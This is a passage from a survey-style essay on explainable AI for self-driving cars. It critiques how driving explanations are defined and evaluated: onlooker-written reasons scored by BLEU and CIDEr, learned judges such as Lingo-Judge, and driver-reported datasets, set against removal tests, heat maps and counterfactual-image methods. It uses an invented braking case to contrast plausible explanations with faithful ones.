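No paper in this breakdown named an investigator, regulator or insurer. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues infer that the remaining 68 were mainly for technical readers. The 20 papers about pedestrians and other vehicles raise another problem of definition, because the survey treats communicating a car's intentions as part of explanation. A sign showing pedestrians the word "stopping" describes an action without giving a reason for it, so it is not an explanation under Omeiza and colleagues' definition.

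Other researchers also blur the distinction between describing what a car does and giving a reason for it. A published summary of *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology, reports that explanations which clarify the car's reasoning work better than those which only describe its actions. To make that comparison, the reviewers had to count descriptions as explanations. Omeiza and colleagues' definition requires a reason, but they list "what are you doing?" among the questions an explanation can answer.

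The Queensland review covers 59 articles, while the other two cover 84 and 135. The totals differ partly because the reviews used different databases, dates and search terms, so they are not reliable estimates of how much research on explainable driving exists.

### Most designs in one survey lacked evidence from users

Omeiza and colleagues also used three labels from Wang and colleagues to record how researchers justified the explanations they designed. "Unvalidated guidelines" means that the researchers relied mainly on their own experience, with no user study to support their claims. "Empirically derived" means that they ran a user study, and "psychological constructs from formal theories" means that they built on psychological theory.

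Their table of 20 works also separates explanations of trained models from explanations of a system's goals and plans. Counting its rows gives these totals:

| Basis of the design | Trained models | Goals and plans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own guidelines alone | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Own guidelines and a user study | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User study | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| User study and psychological theory | 0 | 2 | 2 |
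| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

Twelve of the 20 works were based only on the researchers' own guidelines, and 10 of those 12 explained trained models. The survey's definition requires information to be intelligible, but by the surveyors' coding, most of the works offered no evidence from users that it was. The surveyors marked four of the 12 as serving end-users, although Omeiza and colleagues say such explanations may be unsuitable for that group.

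Omeiza and colleagues call the 20 works a representative subset but don't say how they chose them. Two of the 12 are mainly about robots' plans, and leaving them out changes the count from 12 of 20 to 10 of 18. All the works date from 2021 or earlier, before VLAs for driving.

"Unvalidated" here means lacking evidence about people. Kim and Canny's work on heat maps is among the 12, although Atakishiyev and colleagues describe how it filters a heat map to find which regions of the image actually affect the steering command. That is evidence of faithfulness, which the label does not cover.

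A definition that required an explicit contrast, as Lipton's and Hilton's accounts might suggest, would exclude most of the works in the same table. Nineteen of the 20 works answer a plain "why?", four offer counterfactuals, and only two, both by Omeiza and colleagues, answer "why not?". Every "why?" may contain an unstated contrast, as Hilton argues, but a system that never asks the passenger which contrast she means can only guess.

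### Surveys of language-based driving

Surveys that cover driving with language models have brought back the word "interpretable", often for systems that write text. Hu and colleagues conclude that VLAs have clear advantages in interpretability, but in the same sentence they list aligning symbolic reasoning with continuous control among the core problems still to solve. If a model's reasoning may not match how it controls the car, people can't understand the control just by reading the reasoning. The claim is therefore justified only if "interpretability" means that people can read what the model writes.

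*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear trend towards interpretable "glass-box" agents and an unresolved conflict between the slow reasoning of language models and the need to control a vehicle within milliseconds. One way to avoid that conflict is to let a faster component drive, but the text then gives insight into the language model rather than the component controlling the vehicle.

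The split in vocabulary also exists outside driving. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) compared the words researchers use to define these terms. The most common word was "decision" in definitions of "explanation" and "model" in definitions of "explainability". Researchers can therefore claim explainability, which is a property of a model, but provide explanations of single decisions.

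### A broad definition or a strict one

The case for a broad definition is that people want different things from explanations, and researchers cannot study all of them under one strict rule. Requiring faithfulness would exclude HEADD, because no driving policy controlled its animated cars. It would also exclude every experiment in which researchers write the explanations themselves. Researchers need such studies to learn what passengers make of C. A strict rule would also be hard to apply, because surveyors can check for faithfulness only where the original researchers tested it. Breadth also helped Omeiza and colleagues see that contrastive explanations were rare, since they had collected all the other kinds.

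The argument for a strict definition is based on how people use a survey's conclusions. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) examines when and how explanations can improve safety. Under a broad definition, this question has no single answer. B could help an engineer find the defect in the policy, while C could lead a passenger to stop watching the road. If a survey averaged studies of both kinds, the result would not describe the effect of either kind on safety.

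Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that explainable AI is essential for safe and trustworthy driving, partly because it helps engineers debug a system and investigators determine why it failed. Both uses depend on explanations that are true of the system. Yet their definition of explainability allows outputs that do not reflect what caused the decision, and the 84 papers they review could include some with such outputs. They do say that explanations generated directly from a system's own decision process are generally more trustworthy and verifiable. Their argument supports these explanations much better than it supports explainable AI in general.

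A broad definition is reasonable for choosing which papers to read, but it is a poor basis for claims about safety. Surveyors can avoid most of this problem by recording, for each paper they collect, what its explanations are supposed to report and what evidence shows that they do. Omeiza and colleagues include a column for evidence from people. A second column for evidence of faithfulness would distinguish Kim and Canny's heat maps from those that merely highlight sensible-looking parts of the road.

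## Explanations scored by agreement with human observers

A researcher who defines an explanation as the sentence an informed onlooker would give does not need access to the car's software. She can collect sentences from people who watch driving videos, train a model to write similar ones, and measure how closely the model's sentences match the human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness this way because people describe what a system should have done. But driving researchers have used the method since at least 2018, even in work meant to explain the system itself.

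### Onlookers in the role of driving instructor

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos from cars driven by people. The videos are about 40 seconds long each and total 77 hours. They include more than 26,000 actions, each with a description and a reason.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the reasons. They knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test. Kim and colleagues asked each worker to imagine being a driving instructor, mark when each action began and ended, and describe in separate boxes what the driver was doing and why. One worker might write that the car is moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The workers never spoke to the drivers, so they inferred every reason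 from the video.

Kim and colleagues wanted introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state and represent causal relationships between its input and its behaviour, rather than rationalisations, which justify behaviour after the event. In their view, a rationalisation can help users accept a car but is less helpful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

### Tying the sentence to the driving policy

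Kim and colleagues built a system of two neural networks. The first, the driving policy, predicts acceleration and change of course from recent camera frames and the car's motion. It divides each image into a grid of 240 regions and gives every region an attention weight. The second, the explanation generator, writes a sentence word by word. They trained the policy first, then froze it while training the generator to reproduce the workers' sentences.

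They built three versions of the generator. All three receive the policy's predicted commands, but they get their attention weights in different ways:

- **Strong alignment.** The generator works from the image features as the policy weighted them.
- **Weak alignment.** The generator computes its own weights, and training penalises it when they differ from the policy's.
- **Rationalisation.** The generator computes its own weights without any penalty.

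The penalty for weak alignment is

*L*ₐ = *λ*ₐ Σₜ Σᵢ *α*ᶜₜ,ᵢ (log *α*ᶜₜ,ᵢ − log *α*ʲₜ,ᵢ)

where *α*ᶜₜ,ᵢ is the policy's weight for region *i* at time *t*, *α*ʲₜ,ᵢ is the generator's weight, and *λ*ₐ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an image had just two regions, and the policy gave 0.8 to the one with the brake lights and 0.2 to the one with the truck. With *λ*ₐ at 1, a generator with the same weights would pay no penalty. One with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would pay about 0.03, and one that reversed the policy's weights would pay about 0.83.

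This penalty affects which parts of the image the generator draws on, but not what it writes about them. A generator with most of its weight on the brake lights could still name the truck as the cause, if that is what people usually write about such streets. A large weight also doesn't prove that a region affected the commands, as the dispute over attention showed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to filter out regions with no causal effect.

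### The results and their sampling error

The table gives the scores for the rationalising version and the best setting of each introspective version. BLEU-4 and CIDEr-D measure how many words and phrases a generated sentence shares with the one a worker wrote.

| Version | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 6.52 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 7.07 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
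| Weak alignment | 7.28 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

For the last column, Kim and colleagues picked 250 clips at random and had three people rate each explanation. An explanation counted as correct if at least two of the three rated it "correct" or better.

The introspective versions have higher overlap scores, but part of their lead in the table comes from a difference in training. Kim and colleagues trained the policy used in both introspective versions to concentrate its attention on a few regions, while the rationalising version used a policy without this training. Without it, CIDEr-D was 62.24 for strong alignment and 64.19 for weak alignment, which reduces weak alignment's lead over the rationalising version from 7.5 points to about 2.

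The human ratings are weaker evidence still. The standard error of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 66.0% of 250 clips is 3.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely:

| Version | Clips judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 160 of 250 | 58% to 70% |
| Strong alignment | 156 of 250 | 56% to 68% |
| Weak alignment | 165 of 250 | 60% to 72% |

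Weak alignment beat rationalisation by five clips. Because people rated all three versions on the same clips, a paired comparison could be more precise than these intervals. But even if the two versions had differed on only five clips and weak alignment had won all five, a sign test would give *p* = 0.06. So the ratings don't establish that people find introspective explanations more correct.

Strong alignment, the version most closely tied to the policy, came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the policy may attend to places where a stop sign could be, and that this confuses the generator. If they are right, information the policy used made its explanations look worse to people. But strong alignment trailed rationalisation by only four clips, so the difference may be due to chance.

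### Scoring the braking case by word overlap

Suppose a worker watched the video of the invented braking event and wrote, "A parked truck hid the crossing." A program then scores other sentences against this reference sentence.

For each length from one to four words, BLEU-4 finds the share of a sentence's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the sentence is shorter than the reference. For A, "A truck hid the crossing", the shares are 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. The fourth root of their product is 0.71, and the penalty for being one word short reduces it to 0.58, or 58 on the scale in Kim and colleagues' table. B, "The car ahead showed brake lights", shares only the word "the" with the reference.

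| Sentence | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| (A) "A truck hid the crossing." | 58 |
| "No truck hid the crossing." | 55 |
| (B) "The car ahead showed brake lights." | 0 |

The faithful explanation loses to the unfaithful one, and also to a sentence that denies what the reference asserts.

Another worker might have written "The car ahead put on its brake lights." B means the same thing, but it would still score 0 because it shares no run of four words with that sentence. Researchers usually avoid such zeros by pooling the counts over a whole test set. But four-word matches are still rare, which partly explains why the scores in the BDD-X study are close to 7.

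CIDEr, which has a variant called CIDEr-D, also compares runs of words but gives less weight to those common across all the reference sentences, so "the" adds almost nothing to the score and "hid the crossing" adds a lot. A would again score high and B close to zero against the reference that names the truck.

Both scores depend on which worker wrote the reference. To measure how much workers agree, Kim and colleagues had two people annotate each of 998 videos. Where the two had marked roughly the same stretch of video, they agreed more on what the driver did than on why. The CIDEr score was 143 between their descriptions and 97 between their reasons. Randomly paired reasons scored 28.

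Part of the agreement on reasons also came from the action alone. In 165 clips the two workers described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 201 against each other. When Kim and colleagues substituted a reason from a different video with the same action description, the score was 137. A reason matched only on an action such as "the car slows down" therefore scored about two-thirds as high as one written for the clip itself.

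### A claim about the policy, tested on people's sentences

Kim and colleagues say they explain the policy, but they score their explanations by similarity to sentences that third-party workers wrote. They acknowledge this mismatch, writing that the workers' sentences are "post-hoc rationalizations" and that nobody can obtain a human account of what the policy was "thinking".

In their defence, Kim and colleagues argue that visible evidence often explains an action well enough. A right-turn sign, for example, explains why a driver turned right, whatever she was thinking. They conclude that the workers' reasons reflect typical causes of human driving. They add that biasing the generator towards the policy's state made its sentences more plausible to people, which they consider a good sign. In one example, the policy's attention covered a vehicle in front. The introspective versions generated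 the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, whereas the rationalising version left out that vehicle and generated the explanation that the car was turning right.

This defence is partly convincing for ordinary streets. Kim and colleagues trained the policy to copy human drivers, so it may well respond to the things that people name as reasons. If a generator writes more human-like sentences when it draws on the same image regions as the policy, those regions probably contain the things people name. This supports a general claim about the policy's attention, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is faithful.

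The defence fails when the policy responds to irrelevant things or ignores relevant ones, which is when an explanation matters most. The car in the braking case has this defect, because a hidden crossing has no effect on its speed. A generator that ignored the policy and wrote what instructors usually write would describe a cautious car and score well for it.

The policy in the BDD-X study also never drove the cars in the videos. The workers explained what human drivers did, while the policy predicted what to do from the same recordings. With the settings that gave the best explanations, its acceleration predictions were off by an average of 2.68 m/s², so some reference sentences must explain braking that the policy would not have commanded, or would have commanded much more gently.

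### A fixed list of reasons

In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of wording by replacing sentences with labels. They argue that only a few objects in a scene, such as a red light or a pedestrian stepping into the road, require a driver to act, and that each comes with its own reason. A finite list of reasons should therefore be enough, and researchers can add rare cases, such as a broken tree limb, as they arise.

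Their dataset, BDD-OIA, contains 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, each showing at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the clips with four possible actions and 21 reasons. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021), which uses the same dataset, lists six reasons for stopping or slowing: a red traffic light, a traffic sign, and four kinds of obstacle (a car, a person, a rider or something else). Some of the other labels explain why a car cannot turn, such as "No lane on the left". Few of the systems in Omeiza and colleagues' survey could give this kind of "why not?" explanation.

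Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict actions and reasons together by minimising

*L* = *L*_A + *λL*_E

where *L*_A is the error on the actions, *L*_E is the error on the reasons, and *λ* sets the balance between them. They report that training on reasons made the network's choice of action more accurate, and they say that it exposes the network to the causal link between a red light and slowing down.

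The improvement shows that reasons are useful training data, but not that the network slows *because of* the reason it outputs. The network predicts the action and the reason from the same image features, and nothing in *L* requires one to depend on the other. Xu and colleagues also argue that a car which ran through a junction must have failed to detect either the pedestrians or the light. But a car may also detect something and not respond to it, as the car in the braking case may have done with the hidden crossing.

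In that case, B would become "Obstacle: car" however a person phrased it, which is an improvement on BLEU. But the list has no label for an object that hides something else, so a worker who blamed the truck would have to choose the closest label, which might well be "Obstacle: car" too. A and B would then receive the same label, and a system that reported either would count as correct.

*VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still reports explanation results on the dataset. Its method selects the image regions and the written description that contributed most to the model's decision, which ties the explanation more closely to the model than matching a worker's label does. But the paper illustrates the method's accuracy with a scene in which it identifies a pedestrian crossing the road as the reason to stop. From that example, a reader can judge only whether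 the reason suits the scene, not whether it led to the model's decision.

### Judges that learn what people accept

Another way to handle differences in wording is to train a program to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the British self-driving company Wayve, took this approach. Its dataset has about 420,000 questions and answers about four-second driving clips, including questions about why the driver took an action. For the test set, more than 20 in-house labellers wrote two answers to each of 500 questions. Where answers conflicted, the team collected more and kept the meaning that most people gave.

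The program Lingo-Judge estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct by comparing it with a human answer to the same question. Each question has two human answers, so the program makes an estimate with each and keeps the higher one. It does not receive the video.

Marcu and colleagues checked Lingo-Judge by having people score the answers of 17 models and comparing the resulting ranking with those of several automatic measures. The rank correlation was 0.950 for Lingo-Judge, 0.941 for GPT-4 used as a judge, 0.853 for CIDEr and 0.835 for BLEU. Lingo-Judge took about 10 seconds to score the whole test set, while GPT-4 took more than 13 minutes.

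Agreement on a ranking can hide large errors in the scores themselves, as this comparison shows:

| Who answered | Score from people | Score from Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| People who watched the clips | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Marcu and colleagues' own model | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4V | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| LLaVA, without training on LingoQA | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| FUYU | 17.7% | 45.4% |

Marcu and colleagues tuned Lingo-Judge to the short style of their labellers, using questions from the same test set. They warn that it may rate long incorrect answers highly, and FUYU, a general model for images and text, tended to give long answers. They also do not expect Lingo-Judge to work well on new questions.

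A language model trained on LingoQA's questions and answers, but given no images, scored 38.8%, while the best models scored about 60%. A model can therefore reach roughly two-thirds of the best models' score using only patterns in what people say about driving.

A learned judge would treat B and "The car ahead put on its brake lights" as the same answer, which BLEU-4 cannot do. But if both labellers had blamed the truck, even a perfect judge would mark B wrong. Better judges measure agreement with observers more accurately, but they don't test whether the observers were right about why the car acted as it did. LingoQA tests how models answer questions, not how they drive, so it has no driving policy for the observers to be right about.

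*DriveLM* (2023), another large dataset from the same period, links questions in a graph so that answers about what is in a scene can support answers about what the car should do. One part uses real recordings from nuScenes, and the other uses the driving simulator CARLA, where a rule-based program called PDM-Lite drives the car. Researchers could in principle compare an answer about PDM-Lite's driving with the rule the program followed, which they can't do with dashcam video of a human driver.

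### From the onlooker's reasons to the driver's

*X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) treated the BDD-X sentences as evidence of how people explain driving in general, and took 16,392 of them as a model for the explanations that automated vehicles should give. It used three GPT language models to sort the sentences into 32 driving contexts, such as following another vehicle or obeying a traffic signal, and then analysed the typical vocabulary and grammar of each context.

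They report that the sorting was 91.45% accurate on the sentences for which two human annotators had independently chosen the same context. Accuracy was 60.22% against labels that the annotators settled in a meeting after disagreeing. The lower figure is more informative about sentences whose meaning is open to dispute.

Zadeh and colleagues find that most of the sentences follow a few patterns, such as an agent, an action and an optional cause. They conclude that a car could choose a pattern to suit the context and fill in the details. This is sensible advice on style, and fixed patterns are easier to audit than free text. But "The car slows because a truck hides the crossing" and "The car slows because the car ahead is braking" have the same pattern, so the advice doesn't help a designer choose between A and B. The study also did not test whether passengers find such sentences useful, which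 Zadeh and colleagues leave to future work.

A weakness of BDD-X is that the people who wrote its explanations were not driving. Several of the same researchers, at Queensland University of Technology, addressed this in *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) by collecting explanations from the drivers themselves. They recorded 35 people, five of them licensed driving instructors, who each drove for about 40 minutes on public roads in Brisbane. The dataset contains 2,050 events.

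The drivers gave some explanations in the car and others in interviews after the drive. In the car, they spoke either unprompted or when a researcher in the front seat asked, after an action was complete and it was safe to talk. In the interviews, they watched a 15-second replay of an event from four cameras, and the interviewer asked what they had done, why, what they had noticed, and what could have happened otherwise. If a driver had not made an expected manoeuvre, the interviewer asked why not. There are 1,273 explanations from the car and 1,110 from the interviews, and 333 events have both. The interview explanations are longer, with a median of 19 words against 13.

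These drivers know things that an onlooker can only guess, such as whether they had noticed a pedestrian, so their accounts are better evidence of why people brake. The interviews are less direct than the remarks made in the car because the replay continued for about five seconds after the manoeuvre and reminded drivers of the outcome.

The drivers also seem to talk often about what might happen next, as C does. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues found some anticipation of a future event or risk in about 70% of the explanations from both settings, but that figure depends heavily on the annotator. When three annotators labelled the same 303 explanations, one found anticipation in 71.9% of them, another in 59.7% and the third in 13.2%. The first annotator alone labelled about 85% of the dataset.

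Even a perfect record of drivers' reasons would not make a car's explanation faithful. A model trained on NARRATE learns what a person would have said after making the same manoeuvre. In the braking case, a careful driver might truthfully say that she slowed because the truck hid the crossing. If the car gave the same explanation, it would be false as an account of why the car braked, even though it reflected a driver's own reason rather than an onlooker's guess.

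NARRATE also shows that the usual scores are not very informative when people explain things freely. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues trained several language models to write an explanation from the type of action, the driving context and the car's speed and acceleration. The best BLEU-4 score was 0.036, or 3.6 on the scale used for BDD-X. They point out that different explanations of the same event can be equally valid, so the generated explanations share few phrases with the human ones.

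They also used BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's representations of their meaning. The best model scored 0.895, while an explanation taken at random from another event scored 0.872.

### What 25 people preferred

Some researchers ask people directly which explanation they prefer. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that describes the main hazard in a driving video, draws a box around it and recommends a response. The model uses several video frames to follow movement and one high-resolution image to find small objects. It scored 60.3 on BLEU-4, against 53.9 for Video-LLAMA, an existing video model. Its score is far above those for BDD-X and NARRATE, probably because the reference captions are more uniform and the model is better.

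To support their claims of interpretability and trustworthiness, Gao and colleagues recruited 25 people aged 20 to 32 through campus advertisements, all with at least two years' driving experience. The participants compared the two models' explanations side by side for each of 30 difficult scenes, without knowing which model had produced which.

| Question | Preferred UniDrive | Preferred Video-LLAMA | No preference |
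|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more useful for a safe decision? | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Which describes the scene more precisely? | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Which AI would you trust more in your own car? | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

Each row summarises 750 choices if everyone answered every question. The choices are not independent, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other and everyone saw the same 30 scenes. The margins are wide enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but the results may not hold for older drivers or for routine scenes.

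The preference is harder to interpret. Participants compared two models, so the study can show which one they trusted more, but not whether either deserved their trust. The third question was about an AI in their own car, but UniDrive does not drive. Gao and colleagues describe it as a layer between perception and decision-making that does not replace planning or control. Participants could check the text against the video, but UniDrive had made no driving decision for the text to explain.

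The boxes improve on text alone because they show the reader which object the text refers to. Gao and colleagues recognise the limits of caption scores, since a fluent caption can refer to the wrong object, and they say that an explanation used for auditing must be open to inspection "rather than only plausible". In one of their failure cases, the model chose a large vehicle parked at the roadside and missed a smaller, more distant pedestrian in the car's own lane. They conclude that the size, movement and closeness of objects may bias the model's choice.

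The truck in the braking case is also large, close and parked at the roadside. UniDrive might well name it as the hazard and draw an accurate box around it. People comparing that answer with a vaguer caption would probably prefer it, and they could not tell from the comparison that the car had slowed for the brake lights.

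## Explanations tested by changing what the car sees

A model can learn to write explanations like an onlooker's without being connected to the software that drives the car. Other researchers start from that software and treat an explanation as the part of the input, or the earlier event, that the car's behaviour depended on. They find it by changing the input or the event and running the driving policy again, as the engineers did in the braking case.

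### Measuring the effect of a change

The basic measure is

*E* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

where *x* is the recorded input, *x*′ is the same input with one factor changed, and *f* is the policy's output. Suppose the output is how hard the car brakes, in metres per second squared, and the engineers got these invented values:

| Input | Braking | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scene | 4.0 | – |
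| Truck erased | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Brake lights erased | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The braking depended almost entirely on the brake lights, which supports explanation B ("The car ahead showed brake lights"). The truck's effect is not exactly zero because erasing an object also disturbs the pixels around it, so researchers have to decide how large an effect must be to count. They also have to choose which output to measure. If neither object affected the steering, a study that measured only steering would miss the brake lights' effect on braking.

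A deletion score measures how well an explanation ranks all the factors. Researchers remove parts of the image in order, starting with the highest-ranked part, and average the outputs after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a lower score is better. Suppose braking is 0.1 without the brake lights, 3.9 without the truck, and 0.1 without both. A ranking with the brake lights first scores (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, and one with the truck first scores (3.9 + 0.1)/2 = 2.0.

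This score fails for the cautious car, which slows for either object. Whichever object is removed first, the car still brakes at 4.0, so both rankings score (4.0 + 0.1)/2 = 2.05, slightly worse than the wrong ranking scored for the original car. One remedy is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order of removal. For the cautious car, removing an object has an effect of 0 if it goes first and 3.9 if it goes second, so each object receives 1.95. But the values would be identical for the two versions of the cautious car, which Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause treats differently.

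### Heat maps

A heat map is quicker to produce than a series of removals because the network doesn't have to run again for every object. VisualBackProp, which Bojarski and colleagues published in 2016, makes such maps for networks that steer cars. Each layer of these networks produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where some visual pattern occurs. VisualBackProp averages the feature maps in each layer. It then enlarges the deepest layer's average to the size of the previous layer's, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the original image. A region stays bright only if it was active in every layer.

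This calculation does not use the steering command, so two networks with identical feature maps would have identical heat maps even if one steered left and the other right. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) criticize methods of this kind for lacking a formal measure of how something as large as a whole object affects the output.

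Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, weights each feature map in a late layer by how sensitive a chosen output is to it, then adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. For the braking case, an engineer would choose the braking command as the output. Bright regions would then be those where a stronger pattern would make the car brake harder.

This kind of sensitivity describes the effect of very small changes, whereas the engineers removed whole objects. If the policy is already braking as hard as its settings allow, dimming the brake lights slightly makes no difference. Grad-CAM could then fail to highlight the lights even though the car would not brake without them.

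Some heat maps hardly depend on the network. Zemni, Chen and colleagues warn in *OCTET* (2023) that these maps may only pick out the edges in a picture. The warning comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the map changed. If the map stays the same, it can't explain what the network learned. Even if it changes, it could still highlight regions that made no difference to the decision.

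Even an accurate map shows only where something important is. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car stopped at a traffic light. A map can show that the light mattered, but not that its red colour was decisive. Similarly, in the braking case, a bright patch over the car ahead could reflect its brake lights, size or distance. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) adds that a heat map may not satisfy the steering system's developers, who would have to act on it.

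### Masking what the network attends to

Kim and Canny combined a heat map with a removal test. They trained a network to predict how a human driver would steer, using about 16 hours of video from three sources. The network divides each image into a grid of 200 regions and gives each region an attention weight. Kim and Canny call the next stage causal filtering:

1. Scatter 500 points over the video frames, with more points where the attention weights are higher.
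2. Group points that lie close together into clusters.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster and set every pixel inside it to zero, which blacks it out.
4. Run the network again and measure the effect.
5. Keep the clusters that had an effect and drop the rest from the map.

Kim and Canny found that 62% of the clusters had no effect on the steering in recordings from the company Comma.ai, and 58% had none in recordings from a Hyundai research centre. More than half of what the unfiltered maps highlighted was therefore irrelevant to the steering. They suggest that the network has to attend to anything that might matter, such as bushes in a place where road signs often stand, before later stages can discard it. Their result, published two years before the dispute over attention in language models, already counts against treating raw attention weights as reasons.

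Kim and Canny also showed that attention did not make the network steer noticeably worse. They tested two networks without attention and three settings of their own network with attention. The table gives the average steering error in degrees on test recordings.

| Recordings | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 and 2.58 | 2.44 to 2.56 |
| Hyundai | 1.27 and 1.57 | 1.18 to 1.25 |
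| Udacity | 4.12 and 4.15 | 4.15 to 4.19 |

Kim and Canny describe step 4 in two ways. In their introduction, they measure how much masking a cluster changes the network's output, but in their account of the method, they measure how much it reduces the network's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the human driver. The difference matters when the network is wrong. Suppose a shadow makes it swerve where the human drove straight on. Masking the shadow would change the output a lot and make the network more accurate. A filter that keeps only clusters whose masking lowers accuracy would therefore discard the shadow, even though an engineer needs to see it.

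The black patches are another weakness. The network learned from ordinary roads, which don't contain such patches, so a change in steering could be a reaction to the patch rather than to the loss of what it covered. A patch can also hide an effect. In the braking case, a black patch over the parked truck would still block the view of the crossing, so a policy that slows for hidden crossings would still slow, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the truck had made no difference. To test A ("A truck hid the crossing"), they have to paint in the pavement and the crossing that the truck concealed.

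### Images that change the decision

Counterfactual images avoid black patches because an image-generating network draws the altered scene. Removal tests measure the effect of a chosen factor, whereas this method starts with a different decision and looks for a small change to the scene that would produce it.

Jacob and colleagues published STEEX in 2022. Let *G* be the generative network, *z* the list of numbers from which it draws an image, *M* the model they want to explain, and *y* the decision they want instead. STEEX searches for the *z* that minimises

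*L*_decision(*M*(*G*(*z*)), *y*) + *λL*_dist(*z*₀, *z*)

where *z*₀ is the list for the original image. The first term is large while the model still makes its original decision. The second grows as the new scene moves away from the original, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

The search has to go through *G* because changing pixels directly usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but changes the model's decision. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) points out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argues that they differ in what the changes mean. Restricting the search to realistic scenes makes the explanations easier for people to interpret, but may make them less faithful to the policy. If a policy responded to a faint pattern in the pixels, STEEX could not show it, and would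 instead show some realistic change that also altered the decision.

STEEX sorts the image into 20 kinds of region, such as road, car and building, and keeps their layout fixed, so it can change how a car looks but not where it is. For the driving experiments, Jacob and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from a single image whether a car could move forward or should stop. The classifier did not control a car, so the results concern a much simpler task than driving.

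More than 99.5% of the images altered by STEEX produced the intended decision. STEEX measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. It scored 58.8 on driving scenes, against 141.6 for an earlier method. STEEX also aimed for sparse explanations, which change as little as possible, but counted changes only on portraits of faces. To reverse a judgement about whether someone was smiling, STEEX changed an average of 5.27 labelled features of the face, while two earlier methods changed more than seven.

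In one driving scene, the classifier predicted that the car would move forward once the image was altered to turn the traffic light from red to green and switch off the brake lights of the car ahead. This didn't show whether both changes were needed, so Jacob and colleagues repeated the search and allowed only the traffic light to change. The classifier again predicted moving forward, although a stopped car was blocking the way. In other scenes, green or red gleams on buildings were enough to reverse the decision. An engineer would want to know about both faults, but comparing explanations with human-written reasons would probably not reveal either.

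The 99.5% success rate measures how well the search works, not how well its results explain the original decision. A green gleam that changes the classifier's output to "move forward" reveals a general weakness. But if the original scene had a red light and no gleams, "because there was no green gleam on the building" poorly explains why the output was "stop", even though a gleam would have changed it.

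Jacob and colleagues also trained three classifiers to judge whether a face was young. One saw only the top of the image, one only the middle and one only the bottom. Hats, hair and background changed most in the explanations for the top classifier, noses, glasses and eyes in those for the middle one, and necks, necklaces and clothes in those for the bottom one. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the success rate because the researchers knew in advance what each classifier could use, although faces are much simpler than streets.

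Zemni and colleagues extended the method with OCTET, which can also move, add and remove objects. Its generative network represents a scene as 40 blobs, each with a position, size, shape and appearance. In one scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not choose to stop. OCTET showed that the classifier would have chosen to stop if the car had been closer and its lights had stood out more. Turning on a different car's brake lights had the same effect, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected. In the braking case, a similar search could help explain why the car slowed sharply rather than gently, which B does not address.

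OCTET's images were more realistic than STEEX's, as measured by FID. At their best settings, both methods reached the intended decision at least about 99% of the time. A heavier penalty on changes keeps an image closer to the original but makes the search fail more often.

Zemni and colleagues then tested whether the images helped people understand a model. They trained a classifier to decide whether a car could turn right, and deliberately built in a fault that let cars on the left also affect its decision. Forty participants studied some of the classifier's decisions. Half of the participants saw counterfactual images and half did not. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on new scenes and wrote down what they had understood.

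| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned the left side |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactual images | 70% | 13 of 20 |
| Without explanations | 52.5% | 0 of 20 |

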